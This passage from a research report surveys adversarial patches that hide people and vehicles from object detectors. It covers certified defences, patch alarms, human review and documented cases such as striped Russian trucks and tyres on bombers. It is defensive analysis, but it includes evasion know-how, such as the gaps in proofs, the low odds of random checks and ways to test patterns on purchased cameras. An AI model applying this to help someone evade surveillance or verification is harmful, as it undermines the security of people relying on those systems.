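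An attacker who knew the defence and trained a patch on two of its random versions raised the success rate on stop signs only from 20 to 26 per cent. Training on ten versions worked less well than training on two, although more versions should give the attacker a better picture of the defence. The optimisation may not have run long enough. The patch's success against the ordinary detector also fell sharply, to about 22 per cent in one case, which suggests the same explanation. The 26 per cent is therefore better read as a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

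Running ten extra detectors multiplies the running time by about 13, and cuts the speed on a small onboard computer from 67 frames a second to 5. A faster mode starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly for three frames, and adds 3 per cent to the running time when nothing is wrong. This mode can't help if the detector never finds the object. But most printed patterns fail at longer distances, so a tracker will often have picked up the person before the pattern starts to work.

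Running one detector on several sizes of the same image is a simpler way to add variety. The effects of Hartnett and colleagues' digital patch, and of Hu and colleagues' texture against YOLOv3, depended heavily on the pattern's size in the image. Analysing each frame at full, three-quarter and half size would probably catch patterns this sensitive to size. But as with adding a second kind of sensor, this helps only if the pattern fails in at least one of the versions. An attacker can prepare for this defence by training the pattern with random resizing. Each extra size also adds computing time and chances for false alarms.

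### Can a patch give away the object it hides?

An analyst may not need the detector to find a hidden aircraft if other software flags a possible adversarial patch on the runway. Van Etten tested this at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*. Van Etten overlaid ten published patches on 1,667 satellite image tiles at random sizes and positions, then trained a YOLO-based detector to find them. On 1,029 test images, the detector had an F1 score of 0.999 out of a possible 1.

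The result is less impressive than it looks, because the detector had seen all ten patches in training. The patches were also digital, so they kept sharp detail that a satellite camera would lose. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), the paper on the same test, examines whether "stealthy" patches could hide an object without being detected themselves.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell whether an ordinary photograph contained a patch, and found them much less accurate on unfamiliar patches. The best classifier was right about 99 per cent of the time when tested on the same patch it was trained on. When they trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best combination averaged 77 to 80 per cent, and some averaged as little as 55 per cent. Training on a single patch is a harsh test. Zheng and colleagues'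 retraining results suggest that a larger collection would help, although a defender can't include patches that haven't been made yet.

A patch detector can still be useful as an alarm. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard barely changed AP on images without patches, so their false marks seldom hid a real person. But AP for people doesn't measure false alarms, and a street full of posters and printed shirts could produce many.

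The attacker must also fool the alarm. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the board patch, an attack designed to evade NAPGuard as well as the object detector left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 47, compared with 37 for an attack on the object detector alone. Avoiding the patch detector weakened the attack, but it still cut the AP by about half.

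## Can a detector be proved safe against a patch of limited size?

Researchers can prove that a detector will find certain objects whatever small patch an attacker adds to the image. If the patch can lie on the object itself, the best method in the papers covered here gives this guarantee for only 10 to 23 per cent of the objects in standard test collections, and it runs the detector about 120 times per image. The proofs mostly assume a single patch. Most recent work on proofs against patches concerns classifiers, which don't draw boxes around objects.

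### A guarantee for one object in one image

The evidence that filters and adversarial training work comes from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack can overturn it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can make the system miss a specific object in a specific image. The limits specify the size, shape, number and positions of the patches. The proof holds whatever pixel values the attacker uses and however much they know about the defence, so it covers adaptive attacks and even patterns that no printer could produce.

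Some certificates guarantee that the system will still report the object. Others guarantee only that it will either report the object or raise an alarm. An alarm may be enough if an analyst can look at the frame, but it doesn't show where the hidden object is.

Certified recall is the share of labelled objects in a test set for which the proof succeeds. Calculating it requires the objects' true locations, which aren't available when the detector is in use. An operator can learn that the proof holds for a fifth of the objects in the test images, but not whether it covers a truck that the detector has missed in a new image.

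### A box or an alarm

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) introduced the first certified defence for detectors against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that marks where an object of any kind seems to be.

The second network computes each of its features from a square only 33 pixels wide, and neighbouring squares are 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most

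(32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8

features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 features in an image 416 pixels wide. In ResNet-50, a common network with a similar structure, each feature draws on a square 483 pixels wide, so one patch could affect them all.

The software adds up the evidence for an object in each part of the image and counts negative values as zero, so a patch can remove the evidence from its own 64 features but can't cancel evidence elsewhere. Places with enough evidence form a map of likely objects. The software erases the parts of the map that the ordinary detector's boxes cover, and raises an alarm if a large cluster remains. If the detector reports a box where the map is empty, the software keeps the box, so objects that the second network misses don't reduce accuracy on images without a patch.

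To certify a person, the evaluator takes each permitted patch position and zeroes all the features a patch there could affect. If a cluster remains inside the person's box for every position, every attack results in either a detector box over part of the person or an alarm. The box may still have the wrong label, so a patch that changed "truck" to "bus" could avoid the alarm.

With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, the system raised false alarms on 1.7 per cent of images from KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. At 30 frames a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds.

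### Masking one side of the image at a time

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, guarantee detection without a second network. Their software works in five steps:

1. It divides the image with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones.
2. For each line, it makes two copies of the image and blacks out a different side in each, which gives 120 copies.
3. It runs an ordinary detector on the original image and on every copy.
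4. It discards a box from a copy if more than 60 per cent of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original.
5. It groups similar boxes among those left over, replaces each group with one box that covers them all, and adds these to the boxes from the original.

If a line passes beside the patch without touching it, blacking out the patch's side removes every pixel the attacker controls. The detector then receives the same masked image as it would without an attack, and outputs the same boxes. An evaluator can therefore compute these boxes from the unpatched image, without simulating any attack. The software doesn't have to identify which copy is free of the patch, because it runs the detector on all of them.

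The proof works only if the detector can recognise the object from the part that the clean copy leaves visible. The resulting box must also survive step 4, where an attacker can interfere by creating misleading boxes in the original image. Suppose the box from the clean copy has area m, of which an area o lies outside the object's true box, and the true box has area g. A box that displaces it has to cover more than 0.6m of it, and at most o of that can lie outside the object. The displacing box must therefore cover more than

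(0.6m − o) / g

of the object. If this number is above zero, the system always reports a box that covers at least part of the object, with the right label.

### A person and a patch on a grid

An example image has 10 columns and 10 rows, with a line between each pair of neighbouring columns or rows. A person fills rows 2 to 9 of columns 3 and 4, counting rows from the top, for a total of 16 cells. The attacker has a patch two cells wide and two cells high.

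| Position of the patch | Clean copy that shows the most of the person | Person's rows still visible |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the person (columns 7–8, rows 5–6) | Columns 6–10 blacked out | 8 of 8 |
| On the head (columns 3–4, rows 2–3) | Rows 1–3 blacked out | 6 of 8 |
| On the waist (columns 3–4, rows 5–6) | Rows 5–10 or rows 1–6 blacked out | 3 of 8 |

When the patch is beside the person, one copy shows the whole person and no patch, so the certificate holds if the detector can find people in half an image. When the patch is on the person's waist, vertical lines don't help, because any line that avoids the patch leaves the whole person on the same side as the patch. The detector then has to recognise the person from only the top three rows or the bottom three.

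If the detector draws a tight box around the top three rows, m is 6, o is 0, and the final box covers at least 3.6 / 16, or 22.5 per cent, of the person. If it draws a loose box of 15 cells, nine of them outside the person, the formula gives (9 − 9) / 16 = 0 and the proof fails, even though the detector found the person.

A certificate against a patch anywhere on the person requires the proof to succeed at every patch position, so failure at a single position, such as the waist, prevents certification. The method then can't rule out a successful attack, though one may not exist.

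### How many objects receive a certificate

The table gives certified recall from the two original papers, for one square patch. PASCAL VOC, like COCO, is a collection of everyday photographs.

| Defence and test images | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| DetectorGuard, KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
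| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| ObjectSeeker, KITTI | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

The last column is the most relevant to patches worn by a person or stuck on a vehicle. The papers' results are not directly comparable, because they used different detectors and ObjectSeeker faced a larger patch (1 per cent of the image instead of about 0.6 per cent). When Xiang and colleagues gave both defences the same detector and patch and ignored class labels, ObjectSeeker certified nearly twice as many VOC objects in all three positions. Neither defence greatly reduces accuracy on images without a patch; ObjectSeeker lowered AP on VOC from 94.3 to 92.9.

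These rates use a generous definition of detection, in which a box counts if it covers any part of the object. That is how ObjectSeeker could certify 82.3 per cent of KITTI objects at a setting where it normally finds 80 per cent of them by the usual overlap rule. A box around the entire image would also count, so, as Xiang and colleagues point out, an alarm system could qualify as a detection system by outputting image-sized boxes of all classes whenever it raises an alarm.

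Stricter definitions of a detection give lower certified rates. ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC, averaged over a range of requirements for how much of the object the box must cover, was 34.5 per cent for distant patches and 4.35 per cent for patches on the object. A variant that requires an IoU above 0.50 certified 48.3 per cent of VOC objects, but only against distant patches.

Small objects also lower the rates, because a patch could cover them completely. Nearly half of the objects in COCO are smaller than the 1 per cent patch. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame from a surveillance camera with a 60-degree view, a person standing 10 metres away takes up about 1.1 per cent of the image, while a 24-centimetre chest patch takes up less than 0.1 per cent. Certifying detection of that person against a 1 per cent patch is practically impossible, but certifying it against a realistic patch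 might be achievable. Operators would have to set the patch-size limit for their own camera and distances.

### Computing cost, patch size and number

DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time on one graphics processor and adds almost no time on two. ObjectSeeker needs 120 extra runs of the detector at its standard setting. Xiang and colleagues got it to 25 frames a second, with little loss of certified recall, by using only 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics processors. That is a lot of hardware for one camera, and they suggest checking recorded video or only some of the frames.

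Computing time matters less for satellite images, but the small size of the objects in them is a problem. If the software divides a tile 1,280 pixels wide with 30 lines, the lines are about 41 pixels apart. A car 15 pixels long can easily fall between two lines, and then every copy that removes a patch on its roof also removes the car. More lines would help, but they would require more runs, and the detector would still have to recognise half a car from a few pixels.

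Patch size matters mainly when the patch lies on the object. As the patch grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the image, ObjectSeeker's certified recall fell steadily for patches on the object but barely changed for patches elsewhere. Changing a 1 per cent patch from a square to a long strip had little effect on certified recall.

Two patches are harder to defend against than one, because blacking out one side may not remove both. Xiang and colleagues tried every pair from a set of 40 masks against two patches of 0.5 per cent each. Certified recall on 200 VOC images was 51.7 per cent for distant patches, 24.6 per cent for close ones and 5.1 per cent for patches on the object. They checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates rather than complete proofs. Xiang and Mittal also checked only a sample of positions in their two-patch test.

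### Why a certified defence can score lower

In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, both certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, did worse than the best filters. With one T-SEA patch against YOLOv3, AP for people was about 69 with either certified defence and about 87 with the best uncertified ones. Adding a second patch lowered the certified defences' scores by less than a point. DetectorGuard's score is hard to interpret because the defence may respond to an attack with an alarm, and AP counts only boxes.

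The score of 87 comes from one attack that didn't take the defence into account. Adaptive attacks have cut the scores of such filters sharply, so the score is not a lower limit for other attacks, as a certificate would be. Suppose that, under a known patch, a detector finds 87 of 100 people with a filter and 69 with a certified defence, which has proofs for 18 of them. A new patch might hide nearly everyone from the detector with the filter, but no patch within the limits can hide those 18 from the one with the certified defence. The other 51 have no proof, so a new patch might hide them too.

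The filter is the better choice for an operator worried about published patterns. The certified defence makes more sense against a capable attacker who knows the system, but its guarantee covers only 18 people in 100, which is a weak basis for guarding a site.

### Certification since 2025

Recent patch certificates mostly concern classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question in order to certify models that list every class present in an image. This method could guarantee the answer "there is a person in this image", but not the person's location. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification by using a set of masks that is certain to cover every possible patch position. It leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

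*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a method that extends alarm guarantees to images that the classifier gets wrong, or whose masked copies receive different labels. Earlier methods couldn't certify such images.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that an operator can't tell whether a live image is certified. Older masking methods certify an image only if every masked copy gets the same label as the image itself. A patched image that fools the classifier always fails this test, because the copy with the patch masked gets the correct label. *MRCert* instead looks for one mask after which further masking no longer changes the label. With patches 16 pixels wide, it certified 35.1 per cent of cases on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the leading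 earlier method certified none.

These advances might eventually help detectors, since DetectorGuard's second network is an adapted certified classifier. Xiang and Mittal expected better classifiers to improve it.

Other researchers certify detectors against small changes to every pixel, a guarantee that is more relevant to edited files than to printed patches. One such method, median smoothing, gives guarantees for both boxes and classes, but according to *LipSSD* (2026) it is hard to use where detection must be fast. The same paper reports that formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations directly, doesn't yet work on large detectors. The object-detection test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a much smaller version of YOLOv2 and images of 52 by 52 pixels, a size at which a car park would hardly be recognisable.

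### Attacks outside the proofs

Masks, like filters, can't remove a texture that covers a whole garment or vehicle without removing most of the object. They have the same problem with a printed background under an aircraft, because the pattern surrounds the aircraft and no straight line separates the two. Pulsed light and radio interference can affect the whole image, so neither fits the assumption of one small patch.

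The proofs also cover only hiding attacks. A patch can still create false boxes, and ObjectSeeker may give it more chances to do so, because a false box from any masked copy can end up in the output.

Poisoning is also outside ObjectSeeker's threat model, but the proof doesn't depend on how the detector was trained. If an evaluator certifies an object with a poisoned detector, the certificate also covers a backdoor trigger that fits within the patch limits, because one of the masked copies doesn't contain the trigger. It wouldn't cover a trigger as large as the T-shirt in Ma and colleagues' test, or several triggers spread around the scene.

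Both detector proofs treat each frame separately. In video, guaranteed detections in three of five frames could be enough to start a track, whatever the attack did in the other two. This wouldn't depend on the doubtful assumption that frames fail independently. But a guaranteed box may cover only a small part of the person, and a tracker that matches boxes by overlap might not link it to the next one.

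## Have such attacks been used in practice, and when would an adversary choose them?

Russia has covered bombers with tyres and painted military trucks with stripes, probably to confuse image-recognition software in Ukrainian weapons. No public evidence shows that either measure saved an aircraft or a truck, or that anyone optimised the patterns against a detector. An adversary usually has simpler options, such as a net or a garage, that hide the object from people as well as software. An optimised pattern is most useful when the object has to stay in the open, software searches the images, and nobody checks the images in which the software finds nothing.

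### Is there an easier way?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that if an adversary can reach the same goal more easily without making the model err, research on fooling the model may miss what matters for the system's security. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to ignore a stop sign could compute stickers that fool the software, but that takes expertise and may fail, whereas knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

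They apply the test to a driver who wants to avoid tickets from a traffic camera. A pattern that makes the software misread the plate only leads to a human review, and the reviewer can still read the number. Clear spray, a retractable cover or fake mud would stop both the software and the reviewer from reading it.

Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised defences against faint pixel changes, because they couldn't find a real system where an attacker needed a change that people couldn't notice. That criticism doesn't apply to printed patches, which are visible, but anyone using a patch to hide a vehicle still has to consider other ways to hide it.

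| Method | Knowledge of the detector needed | Would it deceive a person? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net or cover | None | Often | Hard to use on a moving vehicle |
| Decoy | None | Yes, if well made | The real object stays visible |
| Smoke | None | It hides the object but attracts attention | Clears within minutes |
| Moving between satellite passes | None, but the schedule matters | Yes | Fails against continuous video |
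| Garage, tunnel or forest | None | Yes | Restricts movement |
| Adversarial pattern | Usually a copy or a good surrogate | No | May fail at a new distance or on a new model |

A supply truck that has to drive in daylight under drones can't use most of these methods, but it can be painted without being slowed down. Concealment can also arouse suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues describe guards who don't know the faces of people banned from a site but check that everyone entering has their face visible. An intruder there has to look ordinary to the guards while fooling the software. Most adversarial clothing is too conspicuous for that, although the shop-bought T-shirt that Ma and colleagues used as a backdoor trigger might pass.

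The test can understate the appeal of a pattern that costs almost nothing to add. A unit that already covers its vehicles with nets could print a pattern on the nets, and the pattern would only have to help when a vehicle's shape showed through.

### RAND's case against hiding attacks

In December 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They argued that these attacks require too much knowledge of the target and that cheaper methods often work better. After their drone flights, they also judged the patches too small and too sensitive to viewing conditions.

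The party hiding a vehicle can't choose where the camera will be. RAND's drone flew no higher than 400 feet (122 metres), but its report compares this with an aircraft at 25,000 feet watching from about 250 kilometres away. From there, the line of sight is within two degrees of horizontal. A roof patch 1.2 metres long would appear at most

1.2 × sin 2° = 0.04 metres

tall, so the camera would record almost none of it.

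RAND's most direct comparison with simpler methods used sound instead of images. Software that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on average. Computed noise lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56 per cent and a reduced sampling rate to 32 per cent. This supports Gilmer's point, but the comparison put the computed noise at a disadvantage because the team had designed it to fool a transcription system. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that some published results were cherry-picked.

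Zhang and colleagues' evidence on hiding vehicles is thin, though. It comes from one set of flights with one Jeep, three detectors of the same basic design and one attack method. Two of the detectors had not been trained for desert scenes. The researchers acknowledge that success rates depend on the model and that they explored only a few combinations.

They also left out decoys, citing limited time, limited resources and their sponsor's preference. This gap is significant because a false target can waste analysts' time even if they eventually recognise it as false. Enough false alarms could make an operator stop using the detector.

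RAND's own classifier test also weakens the claim about knowledge, because an attacker with no inside information did most of the damage that one with full knowledge could. Attacks on detectors transfer less reliably than attacks on classifiers, so the claim may still be right for surveillance, but RAND didn't measure this.

### Where the obstacles are smaller

Most of RAND's objections concern distant aircraft, but a camera above a warehouse door has a fixed view, and people pass within a few metres of it. If the camera is a commercial model running a lightly adapted public detector, an adversary may be able to buy the same product and test patterned shirts on it at home. The shirts are cheap to print, and failed tests would not alert anyone.

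The simple alternatives are also less useful at a doorway. A hood hides someone's face, but a person detector can still find the body. A large cover might work against the software, but anyone nearby would notice it. A pattern may therefore pass Gilmer's test here, although the wearer would still have to evade the tracker and any second camera.

Another likely use is hiding objects that stay in one place. Zhang and colleagues accept that a very large pattern could suit a stationary or semi-permanent target. Whoever is hiding the target can photograph the site from above and adjust the pattern, much as Du and colleagues did with their street and car park, but also has time to build a roof over the target instead.

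### Documented cases

Several measures outside research resemble the attacks in the papers. The table lists evidence that people use these measures separately from evidence that they are aimed at software and that they work.

| Case | Evidence of use | Evidence that software is the target | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Satellite photographs | Analysts' inference and a US official's remark | No public trial |
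| Aircraft painted on Russian airfields | Satellite photographs | Analysts' inference | No public trial |
| Striped Russian trucks | Photographs on social media | Russian bloggers' posts and experts' inference | No public trial, and a Ukrainian officer denies it |
| Licence-plate sprays and covers | Products on sale | Sellers' advertising | Mostly sellers' claims |
| Adversarial clothing | Products on sale | Designers' statements | Mostly designers' demonstrations |

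Satellite photographs from August 2023 show tyres on the wings and fuselage of a bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres break up the aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse missiles that match camera images to stored pictures. Others thought the tyres might shield the aircraft from drones.

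A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that a US official had confirmed the outlet's earlier explanation. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. This remark describes an effect on software but doesn't establish what Russia intended. The tyres may have been meant to defeat a different technology, since matching an image to a stored picture doesn't require a trained detector.

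SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* reports that tyres laid on Russian aircraft didn't protect them in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, because of how Ukraine carried out the attack. That failure is therefore weak evidence about whether tyres work against missiles that find their targets by matching images.

Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), the airpower analyst Justin Bronk says they are probably decoys meant to fool attack drones with simple image recognition. If so, they are an appearing attack, but painted decoys are also ordinary military deception and might fool a hurried person. Russia repainted some of its Black Sea warships in a way that broke up their outlines, and The War Zone thought the purpose was similar.

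### The striped trucks

The striped trucks more closely match the research on vehicle camouflage. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted with zebra stripes or swirling leaf shapes that extend over the wheels. The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the British navy painted ships in contrasting shapes so that submarine crews would misjudge their course and speed.

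Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse drones' guidance systems. Another blogger said it was meant to counter the Hornet, a US-made drone with AI-assisted targeting. This is stronger evidence of purpose than there is for the tyres, but the bloggers may have been guessing too.

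Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone computed the stripes to fool a detector. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys offers a simpler explanation, that the trucks no longer look like the pictures in the training data. The effect of an arbitrary pattern could range from small, as with the random colours on Hu and colleagues' clothes, to large, as with the random roof patterns in Woo and Lee's software tests.

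The paint also has drawbacks. It makes a truck much easier for people to spot, and Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. In the Modern Ghana article, however, the researcher Branka Marijan warns that training too aggressively on a pattern could make a drone flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Marijan also expects the paint to offer very little protection against drones that rely mainly on thermal imaging.

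A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media that the stripes would not prevent strikes, but Ukraine has a reason to discourage their use. One of the Russian bloggers also doubted that they would affect modern drones. Neither gave figures, such as how often drones found striped and plain trucks on the same roads.

How long any benefit lasts depends on how quickly Ukraine retrains its software. In Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, experts give any vivid pattern a short shelf life, and Humphreys estimates that retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles. Suppose Russia introduces a new pattern every P days, and Ukraine needs R days to collect images and retrain. If each pattern works until the retraining and then stops working, the trucks are protected for a share of the time equal to

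R / P, up to a maximum of 1.

If the trucks get a new pattern every 30 days and retraining the detector takes a week, they are protected 23 per cent of the time. If retraining takes six months, as in an example Moore gives, they are always protected.

Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a significant advantage when the attacker has to go first, because the attack gives the defender new training examples. Ukraine may not need a separate update for each paint design, since ARMOR, the aerial defence that trains on random patches, suggests that varied patterns can teach a detector to rely less on a vehicle's paint.

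### Licence plates and clothing

Drivers have long used sprays, covers and dirt against traffic cameras, and most of these methods are unrelated to neural networks. Florida law prohibits coatings and other materials that interfere with a camera's ability to record a licence plate, and since October 2025 violations have carried criminal penalties instead of a traffic fine. The wording is broad enough to cover adversarial patterns, but the law is not evidence that many drivers use them, because it also applies to ordinary covers and sprays.

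Some designers sell clothes that they say confuse cameras. The Italian company Cap_able makes knitwear with patterns meant to stop a detector from recognising the wearer as a person. Adversarial Fashion, which the designer Kate Rose launched in 2019, covers garments with images of licence plates that are meant to fill plate readers' databases with false numbers. This makes Rose's clothes closer to an appearing attack than a hiding attack.

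People may buy clothes designed to fool detectors as much to make a statement about surveillance as to avoid it, so sales can't show how many buyers rely on them to evade cameras. A designer's demonstration against one version of YOLO is also weak evidence that the clothes would work against a shop or police camera running a different detector.

### Do the attacks work on commercial products?

Tests on commercial systems are rarer than tests on research models, and some of the best evidence comes from cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS 2025) tested published attacks against the sign-reading systems of commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they didn't generalise well, and overall success rates were much lower than the original papers suggest.

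One likely reason is that many of these systems remember a sign after detecting it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore work throughout the car's approach, while an attack that creates a false sign may need to succeed only briefly. Someone wearing a patch faces a similar problem with the trackers in surveillance systems. The results are only indirect evidence about surveillance, since a car approaches a sign along a predictable path and the sign has a standard design.

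Fooling a commercial product can also be much easier than the research suggests. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects whether a picture contains a hot dog. Its users apparently had no special expertise, but they succeeded with objects such as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. An adversary who can try ordinary objects on a camera until one works may not need to compute a pattern.

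Neither kind of test measures how often the patterns would defeat a current surveillance product. To measure that, researchers would have to film people and vehicles with the vendor's own camera, run the footage through the vendor's detector and tracker, and compare the results for the patterns with those for ordinary clothes and paint.

### What human review can catch

A person who looks at a frame will usually notice a striped truck or someone in a bright shirt. But a site with 200 cameras records 4,800 hours of video a day, and watching it all would take 600 people, each following one screen for eight hours. RAND's scenario therefore assumes that people can analyse only a small percentage of the incoming material, and that they review the detections the software reports.

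Reviewing alerts is a good way to catch false targets, but it does almost nothing against a successful hiding attack, because a missed object produces no alert.

Random checks of images without alerts can help, but mainly against objects that stay in place. Suppose a satellite photographs a hidden vehicle once a day for 30 days, and analysts open a random 1 per cent of the images in which the software found nothing. The chance that they open at least one image of the vehicle is

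1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26.

Checking 5 per cent of clips would raise the chance of discovery to 79 per cent. Someone who crosses a yard once, in a single clip, would have only a 1 or 5 per cent chance of being discovered. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect the time it takes to notice an attack to depend on luck, the frequency of spot checks and statistical alerts.

More warnings can also overload the people who receive them. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore describes base defence centres where staff have a few minutes to respond to a drone and have to shout to each other what is on their screens. Users told Moore's team that adding screens made the problem worse. A patch alarm or a second sensor would therefore have to feed into the display that operators already use.

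As a separate safeguard, a human operator can reject a false target, but the more drones they supervise, the less likely they are to notice a truck that the software missed. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), one operator can supervise several Hornet drones and confirm or adjust targets that the onboard software may have identified in advance. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology platform, said that a human always authorises strikes.

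### Official programmes and guidance

In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme to develop defences against a wide range of attacks. Its researchers released free testing tools and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. A later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a team that attacks the US military's own AI systems under realistic conditions.

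SABER is closer to what RAND recommended. Zhang and colleagues advised the military to reproduce published attacks, estimate what each would cost an adversary, and protect its model weights and training data. They also proposed support teams to watch for unusual failures. Once a team recognises a pattern, updating the software may take only hours, but retraining staff could take weeks.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers and buyers common terms for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary guidance and doesn't set a robustness standard that a surveillance detector has to meet.

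### Monitoring arms control by satellite

Analysts who check arms-control agreements already know many of the sites they watch. They can look at every new image of a declared missile base themselves, so a pattern that fools only software would achieve little there. The risk is greater when they search a whole country for undeclared sites.

At 30 centimetres per pixel, images of a country of 1.6 million square kilometres, about the size of Iran, fill roughly 11 million tiles of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. One person spending five seconds on each tile would need about 15,000 hours. So software has to do most of the searching, and analysts may never open a tile in which it finds nothing.

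Size is less of an obstacle for buildings than for vehicles. A roof 100 metres long spans more than 300 pixels at that resolution, enough to show a detailed pattern. But a government could also build underground or make the site look like an ordinary warehouse, which would deceive human analysts as well as detectors.

A pattern might still appeal to a government that wants to avoid obvious concealment. The 1972 US–Soviet arms agreements prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification by satellites and other national means. A patterned roof that software tends to miss would remain visible to people, so it would be harder to denounce than a camouflage net.

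Painted decoys could also cause false detections that lead one government to accuse another of breaking an agreement. Other evidence, such as radar images, ground inspections or an earlier photograph of the same place, could settle many of these cases.

In *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, Jingjie He proposes defences beyond the detector, including better satellite monitoring, training for the people who use the results, risk management that adapts to new threats, and plans for when the system fails. *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), also by Jingjie He, returns to these threats. In a treaty dispute, planning for failure may matter as much as making the detector more robust, because governments need an agreed way to check a site when they doubt the detector's output.
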